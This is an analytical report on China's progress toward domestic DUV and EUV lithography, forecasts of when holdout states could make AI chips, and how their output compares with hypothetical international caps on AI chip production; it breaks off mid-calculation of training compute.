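At its physical limit, a dry scanner with 248 nm light prints lines about 133 nm apart. The densest layers of a 7 nm-class chip have lines about 40 nm apart. In theory, two rounds of spacer patterning could reduce the scanner's spacing to 33 nm, but the fab would still have to cut the lines in the right places. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract for a 248 nm scanner with a specified overlay error of 15 nm. That error would close three-quarters of a 20 nm gap between wires, so the scanner couldn't make these layers.

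Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports SMEE's claim that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines and run more than 92% of the time. A scanner that exposes 100 wafers an hour for 92% of the time processes about 800,000 a year, so just 13 scanners could reach 10 million in a year if SMEE counts every pass through a machine as a separate wafer.

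SMEE also says that image quality matches that of leading foreign machines and that overlay and throughput are "rapidly closing in", which implies that both are still behind. HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* reports that Chinese suppliers make over 90% of the key parts. It also quotes the commentator Song Zhongping, who thinks it is too early to call chipmaking fully Chinese because the hard part is getting a whole production line to work with good yields.

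Until recently, SMEE had sold few machines in China or abroad. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* puts SMEE's share of the world market for 365 nm scanners, its strongest category, at 4%.

A holdout could still use these scanners for AI chips. Many layers of a 7 nm-class chip don't need immersion, and if allied countries stopped supporting imported dry scanners, SMEE's machines could print some of those layers instead. Aishengna can also draw on SMEE's experience with stages, alignment and reliability, though that experience doesn't cover water or the much larger lens that immersion requires.

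### How an EUV scanner works

Almost every material, including air and glass, absorbs EUV light. An EUV scanner therefore works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where a DUV scanner uses lenses.

In ASML's EUV machines, a powerful laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin and turns each one into a plasma so hot that it emits EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers this light and sends it to a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the rest of the scanner. Several mirrors then shape the beam and direct it onto the mask. Six more mirrors shrink the mask's pattern and project it onto the wafer.

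Ordinary mirrors reflect almost no EUV light. The mirrors in a scanner have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and the small reflections from the layers add up. Even so, each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light. With about ten mirrors and a reflective mask, about 2% of the light (0.7^11) reaches the wafer. If each surface reflected only 65%, about 0.9% would reach the wafer, and each exposure would take more than twice as long.

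The mirrors also have to be much smoother than DUV lenses. A bump of height h on a mirror changes the light's path by 2h, because the light travels to the surface and back. On a glass lens in air, the same bump changes the optical path by only about 0.56h. EUV light also has a wavelength 14 times shorter than immersion DUV light. A bump on an EUV mirror therefore has to be about 50 times smaller than one on a DUV lens to have the same effect on the image.

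The mask is a mirror too, with the circuit pattern in a light-absorbing material on top. A particle trapped between the mirror's layers can leave the same defect in every field of every wafer. Fabs cover the mask with a thin film, called a pellicle, to keep dust off. The film has to let EUV light through and survive the heat. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply nearly all the blank masks.

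The wafer stage in an EUV scanner has to move as quickly and precisely as in a DUV scanner, but it works in a vacuum, without air to carry away its heat. The scanner also contains low-pressure hydrogen, which helps keep tin off the mirrors but can damage other parts. Controlling particles and hydrogen takes know-how built up over decades, says Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*.

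### Which part is hardest to copy

An EUV scanner's mirrors are probably its hardest part to copy. Poor mirrors blur and distort the pattern, and longer exposures don't correct that. A weak light source makes the scanner slow, which a state could tolerate for a strategic purpose. Zeiss takes months to make and align a set of mirrors. A holdout also can't easily salvage them from second-hand machines, since ASML has sold relatively few EUV scanners and none to a customer in China.

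People involved in China's EUV programme told Reuters that the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to get mirrors as precise as Zeiss's, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025).

China would need more than good parts to build an EUV scanner. Xataka's *ASML advierte* recounts that Canon and Nikon, which had made scanners for decades, both gave up trying to develop EUV because of its complexity and cost. Ahn cites them as evidence that China can't "brute-force" the technology. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Canon and Nikon needed to earn their money back and had no working EUV scanner to study. China's government cares less about profit, and some of its engineers used to work at ASML.

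### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made any working chips. Tom's Hardware said in its August 2026 overview that the prototype had not exposed a wafer at all.

Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's, working under false names to keep the project secret. China had been recruiting foreign-trained chip specialists since 2019 with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology. His team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

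The government directs the programme through a Communist Party commission on science and technology. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes, which employ thousands of engineers. Some Huawei staff sleep at their workplace during the week and have limited access to their phones.

The prototype includes parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that some of these parts came from auctions in China, including on Alibaba's site. Researchers can build a prototype this way, but a company making dozens of scanners would need a steady supply of identical parts.

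The Changchun Institute of Optics leads the work on mirrors. One source told Reuters that in early 2025 the institute got EUV light to work with a functioning optical system. Its mirrors were still much less accurate and consistent than Zeiss's.

China's government wants the prototype EUV machine to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML had demonstration machines with a 10 W source in 2007, but chipmakers didn't use EUV commercially until 2019. China could move faster because it knows which approach worked, but after a first chip in 2030 it would still have much to do before a fab could run the machine all day.

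Little news about the prototype has come out since. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed to foreign journalists in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Chinese media had claimed in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production of an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this.

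### Light sources

In autumn 2026, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory, showed a different piece of EUV equipment, a prototype light source that works on the same principle as ASML's. The company claims an output of more than 15 W, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% Chinese components. It showed the machine switched off, so outsiders could not check these claims.

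The 15 W figure may also overstate the source's power compared with ASML's. ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, after the collector has lost some of the light. Langdao Silex doesn't say where it measured, but Tom's Hardware suspects in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* that it measured at the plasma, since the company hasn't shown a complete collection system.

The specifications support that suspicion. The laser's power is 1,000 W, and the company says that more than 2% of this becomes usable EUV light. If the share is close to 2%, the plasma emits about 20 W. To deliver 15 W to the intermediate focus, the collector would have to capture all of this light and reflect 75% of it, which no EUV mirror can do. The power at the intermediate focus is therefore probably well below 15 W.

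The table compares this source with others. All the figures come from Tom's Hardware, and the comparison is rough because companies tested their machines differently.

| Source | Date | Power | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML demonstration machine | 2007 | About 10 W | Intermediate focus |
| Cymer, in early ASML scanners | 2012 | Up to 11 W | During wafer exposure |
| Cymer | 2013 | About 40 W | Intermediate focus |
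| ASML, first commercial production | 2018–2019 | About 250 W | Not stated |
| ASML, current production | 2026 | About 600 W | Not stated |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | By 2026 | About 100 W | Not stated |
| Langdao Silex | 2026 | Over 15 W | Probably at the plasma |

Langdao Silex expects to commercialise its source in three to five years. That seems optimistic for a production scanner, since ASML and Cymer took about six years to raise source power from 11 W to 125–150 W, which was still too little for volume production. Tom's Hardware expects the source to be useful only in development tools in three to five years. It could help much sooner with testing resists, inspecting masks and developing mirrors, all of which China needs for its own EUV programme.

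Ahn is also unimpressed. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), he says that the Korean company Esol makes EUV sources for inspection equipment and has printed a pattern with one. Korea could announce that as a breakthrough too, he says, but it would mean little for commercial chipmaking.

Chinese researchers are also working on sources that differ from ASML's:

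- Lin Nan's group hits tin with a solid-state laser, which can be smaller than the carbon dioxide laser ASML uses. It turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into useful EUV light, against roughly 5.5% for a commercially viable source. At that efficiency, it needs about 60% more laser power for the same output.
- Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology vaporises tin with a laser, then heats the vapour with an electric discharge. This is the method behind the 100 W in the table. ASML used discharge sources in some early machines before it settled on lasers.
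- Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a particle accelerator. Electrons would circle a ring in bunches so short that the light waves they emit reinforce each other. The ring would have to be 100 to 150 metres around, and the idea is still an academic project.

The Harbin result is the most relevant to a holdout. If the source ran reliably and its 100 W reached the intermediate focus, it could support a scanner running at very roughly a sixth of the speed that ASML's current sources allow. No commercial fab would buy such a slow machine, but a government might, although building the scanner would still require the mirrors.

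### How to judge the claims

In February 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of the toolmaker Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design-software company Empyrean published a joint article in a Chinese journal. They called their industry "small, fragmented and weak", according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026). China has more than 180 companies that make wafer-fab equipment, and the executives wanted the state to pool money and people to build a Chinese equivalent of ASML.

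The article says that China has made breakthroughs in EUV lasers, wafer stages and optics, but has yet to integrate them into a working machine. The executives want to do so by 2030. Their account deserves some weight because it is unflattering to their own companies, but they were also asking for state support, which is easier to justify for a weak industry. They have more reason to overstate how close the separate parts are to being ready than to understate the problem of integration.

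Tom's Hardware sees Aishengna's absorption of the Yuliangsheng and SMEE teams as the first result of this pressure to consolidate. But Aishengna dates from 2023, so the government may have begun consolidating well before the executives published their article.

CSIS recommends scrutinising each announcement separately. It says that local governments, universities and companies exaggerate their progress to win recognition and money from Beijing, and that the national government uses good news to persuade other countries that export controls have failed. Ahn and another Korean academic gave Jo much the same explanation for the publicity around EUV.

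CSIS gives the example of a machine from Hangzhou that draws circuits with an electron beam. Officials advertised its precision of 0.6 nm, which sounds better than EUV, but the machine is far too slow to make chips in volume because the beam traces the pattern point by point. High precision may therefore not be evidence that a fab can use a machine. The same applies to a claim, relayed by TrendForce, that a Nanjing company cut the variation in line width across a wafer from ±2.1 nm to ±0.8 nm. That would be an improvement, but it is weak evidence for the accompanying suggestion that China is approaching 3 nm chips with DUV.

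This advice works well for publicity like SMEE's and Langdao Silex's but is less helpful for Aishengna and the Shenzhen laboratory, which have announced nothing. Outsiders learned about both from anonymous sources, and Reuters reported on the EUV prototype most of a year after the laboratory had finished it. Fouquet had said earlier in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach that stage, according to Jacobs.

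Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published throughput and yield, for deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027, and for a first exposed wafer from Shenzhen. China might not disclose any of these. Teardowns of finished chips would help detect EUV, because a dense layer printed in one exposure looks different from one made with spacers and cuts. They would hardly help detect Chinese immersion scanners, since a layer from a good one would look much like a layer from an ASML machine. Governments enforcing a cap would have to rely on intelligence from inside the fabs and on unusual orders for Japanese parts.

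## How long a holdout state would need

How long a holdout would need depends on how many AI chips it wants and which foreign inputs it loses. China already makes AI chips, and it could multiply its output within several years as long as its ASML scanners keep working. If they wear out, China would have to replace them with its own. Forecasts of when it could do that range from about 2028 to 2038, partly because forecasters define a working scanner differently.

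### From ASML's history to a forecast

The AI Futures Project published the most carefully explained forecast in June 2026, jointly with the publication The Substrate. It covers two milestones: production of 7 nm-class chips on Chinese immersion scanners, and production of 5 nm-class chips on Chinese EUV scanners. Both require large-scale commercial production, so a machine that prints a few good chips in a laboratory would not count.

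The forecast starts from base rates, simple estimates of how long similar work took in the past. ASML is almost the only precedent, so the dates come from its history.

| Year | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Nikon delivers the first DUV machine for research | |
| 1991 | ASML ships its first commercial DUV machine | |
| 1997 | | The EUV LLC consortium begins commercial development |
| 2004 | ASML ships its first immersion machine | |
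| 2006–2008 | | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2009 | ASML ships the NXT:1950i | |
| 2010 | | ASML ships its first full prototype, the NXE:3100 |
| 2015 | ASML ships the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips | |
| 2017 | | ASML ships the NXE:3400B for volume production |
| 2018 | TSMC starts 7 nm production | |
| 2019–2020 | | Samsung and TSMC use EUV commercially, first at 7 nm, then at 5 nm |

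The AI Futures Project turns these dates into forecasts in two ways. First, it measures how long the world's chip industry took to develop a technology and adds that time to the year China started. Second, it matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML needed to get from that machine to the milestone.

| Milestone | Time it took | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
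| 7 nm on immersion DUV, by industry | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2002, SMEE's founding | 2032 |
| | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2011, SMEE's first 248 nm machine | 2038 |
| 7 nm on immersion DUV, by machine | 8 years (2007–2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
| | 11 years (2007–2018) | 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm on EUV, by industry | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
| | 23 years | 2021, when Huawei took a central role | 2044 |
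| 5 nm on EUV, by machine | 12 years (2008–2020) | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| | 14 years (2006–2020) | 2025 | 2039 |

The DUV dates cluster around 2035, and the EUV dates run from the late 2030s into the 2040s. The AI Futures Project concludes that anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs strong reasons.

The comparison between industries is the weaker of the two. Nobody in 1988 was trying to build a scanner for 7 nm chips. Toolmakers developed each generation when chipmakers were ready to pay for it, so part of those 30 years was spent waiting for demand, which a country that aims directly at 7 nm doesn't have to do.

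A different problem makes both methods too optimistic. They draw on the one company that succeeded with EUV and leave out Canon and Nikon, which gave up, so the resulting base rate doesn't account for the chance that China never succeeds.

### What could make China faster or slower

China can copy ASML's design without repeating the experiments behind it, such as trying to make EUV plasma from xenon before switching to tin. Its engineers can also learn from people who have done the work. Sources in the Shenzhen project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML staff, and SMIC's rise owed much to Liang Mong Song, who brought engineers with him from TSMC and Samsung. In a 2021 survey, seven industry experts rated skilled people as about as important to China's toolmaking as investment, blueprints and inspection equipment combined.

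The AI Futures Project also expects cyber theft, salvaged foreign parts and state money to help China. The country's main chip investment fund has $48 billion to spend in its current phase. Chinese suppliers also know that their government wants EUV, while ASML's suppliers were unsure it would ever be profitable. AI systems could speed up software and simulation work, though less so if a cap slowed AI progress.

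ASML had other advantages. TSMC, Samsung and Intel invested in it and tested its machines in the world's best fabs. Chinese fabs have less experience and, until recently, avoided Chinese scanners whenever they could buy ASML's. Export controls on other tools also make testing harder, because engineers with poor yields and weak inspection machines can't easily tell whether the scanner or another step caused a defect. ASML's suppliers, such as Zeiss, were already world leaders before EUV, and one lagging part can hold up a whole machine.

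The AI Futures Project doesn't combine these adjustments into a final date, but ASML's EUV history gives some idea of their size. Getting from the consortium to a full prototype took 13 years, and reaching 5 nm production took another 10. Known designs and hired engineers save time mainly in the first period, since ASML already had the right design in 2010 and still needed a decade to make it reliable and fast. If China has a machine like the 2010 prototype between 2028 and 2030, the dates that officials and project insiders give for a first working chip, another ten years would lead to 2038–2040. If money and experience halved that decade, China would reach the milestone in 2033–2035, which seems a reasonable early limit.

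A holdout state could settle for less than either milestone. It doesn't need commercial production, and a few dozen slow scanners might be enough. A state that wanted only a modest output would therefore probably reach it before the dates in the table.

### What the production news of July 2026 changes

A month after the forecast came out, news broke that Aishengna had begun making immersion scanners. The forecast is about large-scale production of 7 nm-class chips, and nobody has reported even small-scale production on these machines, but ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project.

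The AI Futures Project had also accounted for most of the news. It knew that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's scanner and that mass production might start in 2027, and it expected the 2027 machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i. Aishengna started production in 2026, with about five machines. If those machines match the 1950i, which dates from 2009, progress at ASML's historical pace would bring 7 nm capability six to nine years later, in 2032–2035, one year earlier than originally calculated.

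The news does weaken one argument for a late date. Fabs' reluctance to use Chinese scanners was a large part of the case for slow progress, but SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are all supposed to receive machines. The news also makes 2038 look less likely. James gives that year in a headline for the first viable Chinese 7 nm-capable scanner. It is the latest date in the DUV range, and it is based on SMEE's early history rather than the Yuliangsheng team's recent work.

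Alignment is the main capability still unproven in Chinese scanners. The better of two scanners that the Chinese government promoted in 2024 had an overlay error of just under 8 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company develops 65nm capable lithography machine for domestic chipmaking*. The error is about 2.5 nm for the ASML machines that print SMIC's 7 nm-class chips. The forecast would be wrong if SMIC shipped chips in volume before 2032 with their tightest layers printed on Chinese scanners.

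### Other forecasts

Analysts at the bank UBS looked at patents rather than machines and found Chinese filings on light sources and lasers about as mature as ASML's were in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Patents show what engineers are working on, but not whether the parts work together. Light sources are also probably easier to copy than mirrors.

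RAND, an American research institute, asked volunteers on its forecasting site two questions in late 2024. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) required an immersion scanner that could process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of a leading ASML machine, by the start of 2026. *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) required 90 wafers an hour by the start of 2030. Prototypes didn't count for either question. The forecasters had about five weeks to answer and received no scores, so they had less reason than usual to be careful.

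In May 2026, RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compared this crowd with a Delphi panel, a group of experts who discuss and revise their estimates. The panel was slightly more accurate and stressed how little time China had, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026). Only the DUV deadline had passed by then, so this single result is weak evidence about which method is better.

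Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are the most optimistic about China. They have answered *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* and *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023), which is about immersion scanners. Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho is much more doubtful in The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026).

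| Forecaster | Date | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Late 2024 | 37% by 2026, at 140 wafers an hour | 45% by 2030, at 90 wafers an hour |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | 80% for volume production before 2028 | – |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Ahn | April 2026 | – | Volume production unlikely within a decade |
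| Metaculus | June 2026 | – | 87% for volume production before 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Around 2035, for 7 nm-class chips | Late 2030s or later, for 5 nm-class chips |
| UBS | September 2026 | High volume in 2–5 years | No viable machine within a decade |

The DUV forecasts from UBS and the AI Futures Project are several years apart, but they are for different events. UBS expects Chinese companies to make immersion scanners in quantity and chipmakers to start using them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. Those scanners could be accurate enough for 28 nm-class chips but not for 7 nm. If China is where ASML was in 2004 and moves at ASML's pace, it would have a 7 nm-capable scanner in 2037 and commercial 7 nm production in 2040, later than the AI Futures Project expects. The same comparison puts China's first commercial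 use of EUV in about 2041.

The Metaculus figure of 87% for EUV, based on answers from only 51 people, is hard to reconcile with the others. Going by its title, the question is only whether a Chinese fab uses EUV, so a relaxation of export controls might count, but that seems unlikely to explain so high a figure. To make chips in volume before 2033, China would have to get there less than eight years after the Shenzhen prototype, while ASML took at least eleven years after its comparable machines. Another Metaculus question, *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), had a median answer of November 2027, but the AI Futures Project points out that a single working prototype might satisfy its wording. A prototype might also fit Patel's description of "pre-commercial" machines, which applied to ASML's EUV tools for 13 years.

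### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated what SMIC can do with foreign machines. In September 2023, weeks after Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm-class processor from SMIC, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress that she had no evidence SMIC could make such chips at scale. SMIC has since used its 7 nm-class process to make processors for millions of phones and AI chips for Huawei.

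Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, came closer on timing. He predicted in 2023 that China would reach 5 nm, and in *Huawei announces 5nm* (Hutcheson, 2025) he judged that Huawei had done so a quarter early. The laptop chip behind that claim turned out to use SMIC's N+2 process. N+3 appeared in a phone by the end of 2025, about when he had expected a 5 nm process, but it is still closer to 7 nm-class. Hutcheson also calculated that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept gaining a quarter on each generation. That is a long extrapolation from process names that don't mean the same thing at SMIC and TSMC.

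Predictions about Chinese-made machines have mostly been too early, by years in the case of the government's target for immersion scanners and SMEE's promises of a 28 nm machine. In March 2025, *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* reported plans for trial production of a Chinese EUV machine in the third quarter of that year and mass production in 2026. Neither appears to have happened. The RAND crowd put the chance of a fast immersion scanner by 2026 at 37%, which was also somewhat high, since the only known candidates at that date were still in testing.

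ASML's chief executive, by contrast, underestimated China's progress in 2025 when he said an EUV prototype was many years away. The Shenzhen laboratory had already finished one. Secret projects can therefore be further along than outsiders think, but a prototype is still far from a production machine, and the optimistic forecasts have failed at that step.

Estimates of how far behind China is are harder to check. ASML's chief executive put the gap at 10 to 15 years in 2024 (Shilov, *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*), while Goldman Sachs analysts put SMEE 20 years behind (Tom's Hardware, *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools*). The AI Futures Project's matching of machines implies a gap of 17 to 19 years, and UBS's patent evidence implies 22. These estimates don't predict how long catching up will take, since a follower can move faster than the leader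 did.

This record suggests favoring the early end of a forecast range if China can keep using ASML's machines, and the late end if it has to build its own.

### A timeline for three cases

How long a holdout would need to reach a given output depends on the essential input that takes longest to obtain. The table estimates when three kinds of holdout could make their first AI chips, 1 million H100e a year (about what China makes now with some foreign memory), and 10 million H100e a year. The dates are rough judgements based on the estimates in earlier sections, and they assume that suppliers act at the start of 2027.

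| Holdout | Any AI chips | 1 million H100e a year | 10 million H100e a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, tools still serviced | Already | 2027–2028 | 2029–2033 |
| China, cut off from tools, parts and service | Already, with a possible break of up to a year | 2027–2029, but perhaps not for long | 2035–2045 |
| A state with no advanced fabs, such as Russia | 2032 to the late 2040s | 2040 at the earliest | Too distant to estimate |

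#### China with its tools still serviced

In this case, China gets no more foreign memory or immersion scanners, but foreign companies maintain the machines it already has. Its output drops at first, because almost half of Huawei's computing power in 2026 comes from chips with foreign HBM.

Replacing that memory should take a year or two. An N+3 wafer with middling yields provides dies for about 20 working Ascend 950s, or 10 H100e. Making a million H100e in a year takes around 8,000 wafer starts per month, or 22,000 with low yields, and SMIC probably has that much capacity already if Huawei makes fewer phones. Using ordinary DRAM for all the extra chips would be quickest, taking little longer than SMIC's eight-month production cycle. Using HBM would mean waiting for CXMT to fill its new lines. At HBM3 yields, the 33,000 wafer starts per month that CXMT and XMC plan for the end of 2026 would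 supply enough memory for about 650,000 H100e a year, and the remaining chips could use ordinary DRAM.

Making ten million H100e would take about 80,000 wafer starts per month for AI dies, and phone chips would take another 10,000. If SMIC and its Chinese partners add 4,500 monthly wafer starts each quarter, as Patel and colleagues expect, they would reach 90,000 between mid-2028 and the end of 2029, depending on their capacity at the start of 2026. Finished chips would come out at that rate eight months later. A lack of money is unlikely to slow this expansion. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on fab equipment to rise from $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

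The early date in the table, 2029, applies only if most of these chips use ordinary DRAM. In Epoch AI's optimistic projection, China makes enough HBM for 8 to 18 million H100e in 2030. The late date allows for this supply arriving three years later than projected, for example because CXMT can't buy enough machines for stacking memory. Scanners don't limit output in this case, since even on cautious assumptions 90,000 wafers a month need only about 105 of the 298 newer scanners China has imported.

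#### China with tools, parts and service cut off at once

At first, fabs would keep producing chips with their existing machines and their stocks of parts and chemicals. The most likely cause of an interruption is a shortage of photoresist, which might stop the most advanced lines for several months while fabs switched to Chinese resist.

After that, China could probably still reach 1 million H100e a year, because it already has most of the machines needed. Sustaining that output would be harder, since it takes 10 to 33 working immersion scanners (3 to 26 for the logic dies and about 7 for the HBM). China would first have too few scanners between 2030 and the end of 2031 if half the newer ones failed each year, or between 2034 and 2038 if a quarter did. Nobody outside the fabs and ASML knows which rate is closer to the truth, and the scanners' falling accuracy could end 7 nm-class production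 sooner.

Chinese scanners would have to take over by then. The AI Futures Project puts the arrival of 7 nm-capable machines between 2032 and 2038, so in the worst case China would spend about eight years with too few scanners to maintain its present output, and in the best case there would be no gap. During a gap it would still make some chips, since output falls in proportion to the number of scanners. Less accurate Chinese machines could print the easier layers in the meantime, but the critical layers account for at least 24 of an estimated 40 immersion exposures per wafer. At the faster failure rate, moving all the other exposures to Chinese scanners would therefore gain less than a year.

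A cut-off would also delay the Chinese scanners, because Aishengna still buys critical parts from Japan. But ASML had a 7 nm-capable scanner on sale three years before TSMC used immersion DUV for commercial 7 nm production, and a desperate holdout might not wait that long.

Making 10 million H100e a year would take roughly 65 to 160 scanners for logic and memory together. At the faster failure rate, China would have fewer than 65 left by early 2029, before it could build the other fab capacity. It would then have to wait until Chinese companies could make good scanners, and another three to eight years for them to make enough at 20 a year, the rate Aishengna plans for 2027.

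#### A state with no advanced fabs

Other holdouts would start far behind. In Russia, for example, the largest chipmaker, Mikron, makes chips at around 90 nm, and the country's industry finished its own 350 nm lithography machine only in the mid-2020s.

The Institute for Physics of Microstructures, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, has nevertheless set out a roadmap that skips immersion DUV. It wants to build EUV machines that use 11.2 nm light from xenon plasma instead of ASML's 13.5 nm light from tin. The roadmap calls for a machine for 40 nm-class chips in 2026–2028, one for 28 nm-class chips in 2029–2032 and one for chips below 10 nm in 2033–2036. Xenon leaves no tin on the mirrors, so the light source could be simpler. But the different wavelength requires different mirror coatings, and Russia couldn't simply use the masks and resists that the rest of the industry has developed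 for 13.5 nm.

Even the 28 nm machine could be used to make some AI chips. Google's first AI chip, the TPU of 2015, used a 28 nm process and performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. About 22 of these TPUs equal one H100 on paper, although they could run models but not train them. If Russia kept to its roadmap and then took two or three years to equip a fab, it might make such chips between 2032 and 2035.

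China's experience suggests a much longer wait. The Chinese scanner maker SMEE was founded in 2002, and Chinese companies started making immersion scanners 24 years later, with far more money, a large domestic chip industry to sell to and access to foreign parts. Sanctions cut Russia off from most foreign chip equipment in 2022, so if it also took 24 years, it would reach that point in 2046, and that is for the scanner alone.

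Competitive AI chips also require a 7 nm-class process and fast memory. SMIC took about 22 years from its founding to reach 7 nm, and CXMT, founded in 2016, is only now starting to make HBM3-class memory. Both used imported machines throughout. Russia could do some of this work in parallel, but to make 1 million H100e a year before 2040, it would have to keep to a roadmap more ambitious than anything China has managed and then expand production very quickly.

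Foreign help would change these dates more than anything Russia could do itself. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, plans to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027 using ASML's machines and IBM's technology. A state that bought a complete fab before a cap existed could therefore start mass production in about five years, though it would still depend on foreign companies to service the fab. If China also stayed outside the cap, another holdout could try to buy Chinese chips instead.

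The countries that supply the chokepoints could also become holdouts. South Korea is the clearest example, since Samsung makes advanced logic dies and HBM and already has EUV scanners. If South Korea left a cap, it could immediately make AI chips far better than China's and continue until it ran short of parts from ASML and chemicals from Japan.

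## Whether output outside the cap would defeat it

If other countries froze their production of AI chips at today's level, China's output would remain small compared with theirs for several years, but it would immediately become a major producer if they cut production to a tenth. Whatever the limit on other countries, training one dangerous system might take only a small part of what Huawei already makes.

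### China's share under three caps

The table compares Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output with three limits on everyone else: a freeze at Nvidia's 2026 output, a cut to a tenth of that, and a halt. The ratios are calculated from these figures.

| Huawei's yearly output (H100e) | Freeze at 23 million | Cut to 2.3 million | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 million (2026) | 4% | 38% | All new chips |
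| 1 million (2028, Chinese HBM only) | 4% | 43% | All new chips |
| 12–18 million (2030, optimistic build-out) | 52–78% | 5–8 times as much | All new chips |

Even the freeze would mean giving up a lot of computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, so holding production at 23 million would remove about three-quarters of that.

A cap would also cover suppliers other than Nvidia. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If those shipments come to 6 million H100e for the year (a guess), the frozen total would be 29 million. Counting China's other chip designers raises its output to about 1.1 million, which is still about 4% of the frozen total.

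One year's production is also an incomplete measure, because AI chips last for several years. Suppose a cap begins in 2027. The next table gives Huawei's total output from 2026 to 2030 as a percentage of Nvidia's. The growth case assumes 1 million H100e in each of 2027 and 2028, about 4 million in 2029, and 12 to 18 million in 2030.

| Huawei's output | Freeze | Cut to a tenth | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
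| Stays near 1 million a year | 4% | 15% | 21% |
| Grows to 12–18 million by 2030 | 16–22% | 59–77% | 82–108% |

So even after a halt, Huawei would need about four years of very fast growth to match what Nvidia made in 2026 alone.

That growth depends on machines China hasn't bought yet. The AI Futures Project says China can't expand its most advanced production without imported immersion scanners until it has good enough ones of its own. Analysts at the broker Bernstein think the MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. Both probably overstate how much new scanners matter, since China already owns many more than its AI chips need. But a ban that also covered machines for etching, deposition, inspection and stacking memory could largely stop the expansion until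 Chinese toolmakers could supply those machines themselves.

If such a ban held SMIC at 20,000 to 60,000 wspm, the range of estimates for 2026, phone chips would take about 8,000. The rest could make roughly 1.5 to 6 million H100e a year, assuming a 35% yield for 400 mm² dies. That yield is uncertain, but Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports a similar figure of about 40% from industry insiders, without giving a die size. Chinese HBM would be enough for only about 650,000 H100e at today's memory yields, or 1.9 million if CXMT matched SK Hynix's yields.

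Without imported tools, China would therefore still make between a twelfth and a half of the optimistic 2030 figure. That is 7–26% of world output under a freeze, but 65–260% of output after a cut to a tenth. Stopping tool imports would keep China a minor producer under a freeze, but not under a much tighter cap.

### What a million H100e could train

The number of operations in a training run is:

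operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. For a million H100e at 30% utilisation for 90 days, with 16-bit numbers:

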